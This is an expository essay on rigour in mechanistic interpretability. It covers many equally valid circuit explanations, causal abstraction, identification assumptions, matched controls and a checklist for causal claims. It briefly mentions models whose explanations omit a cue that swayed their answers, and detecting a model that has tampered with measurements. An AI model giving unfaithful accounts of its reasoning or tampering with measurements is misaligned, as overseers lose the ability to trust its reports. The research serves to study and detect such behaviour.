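Many hypotheses about the same network can get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The activity in each circuit was consistent with an average of about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

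They also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. One way to compute XOR is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". An algorithm matched perfectly if copying activity from one input's run into another's always had the effect on the network's output that the algorithm predicted. With two candidate algorithms, the search found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each. The interventions therefore did not identify a single algorithm or a single location for it.

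The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Many of these may be nearly identical, so the counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Nobody can count every circuit in a large language model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

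*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how a simple algorithm can faithfully summarise a complicated network. Researchers apply this theory, also called causal abstraction, when they search for an algorithm inside a network. In large networks, one of the algorithm's variables may be spread over many units, so researchers train an alignment map that converts activity into new coordinates before a patch and converts it back afterwards.

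Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that no layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activity. A complex enough map can then identify which input produced the activity and substitute whatever activity leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In that case, the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

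The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did. On the task with Mary and John, flexible maps matched an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The linear restriction makes the test informative again, but the conclusion then depends on the network storing the relevant variable linearly.

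### Stating the assumptions

An identification assumption, such as linear storage in that example, is something that must be true for the data to settle a claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state these assumptions, as economists usually do. The paper lists three for patching. The circuit must include every route that contributes to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the chosen measure must capture the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect can't confirm the second assumption, because a patch that works through a dormant route can also have a large effect.

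Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probes. Eight of the abstracts implied a causal claim, and the other two made one explicitly without saying what would justify it. The table shows how many papers met each of the other standards.

| Standard | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
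| A test that could falsify the causal claim | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear distinction between a good score and evidence for the assumptions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising, because such sections aren't customary in this field and a paper can discuss its assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two people coded a larger sample of 30 and found no dedicated sections, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title, so their result is very weak evidence about the full papers.

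The second row is more worrying, though the coding may be too harsh. One of the seven papers without a falsification test is the 2023 study that identified GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John. According to Redwood Research, the study did check that the circuit preserved the behaviour and included the redundant parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later tested published circuits more formally. It found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well they reproduced the full model, so those two circuits included connections they didn't need.

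Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that justifies it;
- list the assumptions and the evidence for them;
- test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Olsson and colleagues, whose paper was not in the audit, had already done much of this by grading each argument and listing its confounders. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such statements could become boilerplate. A list of confounders is most useful when it leads to a new experiment.

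### Effects larger than a matched control

Researchers can directly test the assumption that an effect comes from the variable they name. Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard for this in *What Would Falsify It?* and applies it to models that explain their own answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but a model might still use the cue internally when it writes an explanation.

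The proposed standard is to subtract the effect of a matched control that contains no information about the variable:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

In one test, the directions of activity in Llama-3.2-3B that encode which option the expert had named explained about 95% of the relevant variation on new questions. Erasing them changed the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation only about 0.28% as much as a different cue would. This effect was still reliably larger than that of erasing random directions with similar statistics.

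Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions the same way, but with scrambled labels for the named option. These control directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, leaving a specific effect of about 0.07% to 0.11%. The control's share had to be below 50% even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, so the result failed. Without this control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

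Patching whole components had the same problem. Copying activity from the model's answer into its explanation changed the prediction by 0.194 when the activity came from a prompt with the original cue, and by 0.189 when it came from a prompt whose cue named another option. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activity from another run, regardless of the cue in that run.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass on one measure. But the edit to its activity was about three times as large as in the scrambled control and twelve times as large as in the random control. Although the directions all had the same length, the size of an edit also depends on how much activity lies along its direction. The larger edit could therefore explain the larger effect.

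An intervention that fails this standard has not established the claim, but it has not disproved it either, because the model may use the cue through a route that the experiment didn't test. Even a clean pass could not show which change caused the effect, because changing the named option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained.

### The dispute over rigour

For some purposes, it may not matter which of several explanations is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that incompatible explanations can be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

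Pragmatic interpretability judges methods by their measured usefulness. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend testing methods on tasks where success would mean progress towards the researcher's ultimate goal. This avoids relying on internal scores, such as the sparsity of an autoencoder's features, that may reveal little about the network.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research came to a similar view after helping develop causal scrubbing. In a later comment on the original post, he wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network other than a toy model, and that he didn't expect anyone to. The method's low scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. He now thinks researchers who use models' internal activity should measure how much it helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model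 has tampered with measurements. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had supported existing explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic.

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims need causal precision to generalise. Success on a chosen task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on unfamiliar data.

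Researchers disagree mainly about how far a good result generalizes beyond the cases tested. If adding a steering vector makes a model refuse 500 varied harmful requests, that is good evidence that the vector will work on similar requests, whatever the mechanism. To judge its effect against a new kind of jailbreak, a researcher must either test that jailbreak or understand why the vector works.

Joshi and colleagues accept that the precision needed depends on the use. A classifier needs only a representation that keeps the classes separable, steering may need the right group of directions, and editing a single fact needs the individual directions. Pragmatic tests are a sensible way to choose a tool, but they are too weak to establish why a network behaves as it does, since all the incompatible accounts of the XOR network predict its output perfectly.

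### A checklist for causal claims

1. Write down what each rival explanation predicts before running the experiment, and choose a test on which the predictions differ.
2. Include a matched control, and check that its edits are the same size as those in the main intervention.
3. Vary the strength of the intervention. If a part causes a behaviour, partial changes to it should have the effects that the explanation predicts. Vary the control in the same way, because general damage also tends to grow with the size of an edit.
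4. Test in both directions, by removing the part and by adding it where it is missing. If removal does nothing, look for a backup before calling the part irrelevant.
5. Repeat the whole experiment, including the control, with several seeds.
6. Claim no more than the experiment tested. State the models, the inputs, the replacement values and whether the intervention took place during training or afterwards. Evidence from ablating heads in a small model supports a causal claim about that model, and a claim about a much larger one needs its own test.
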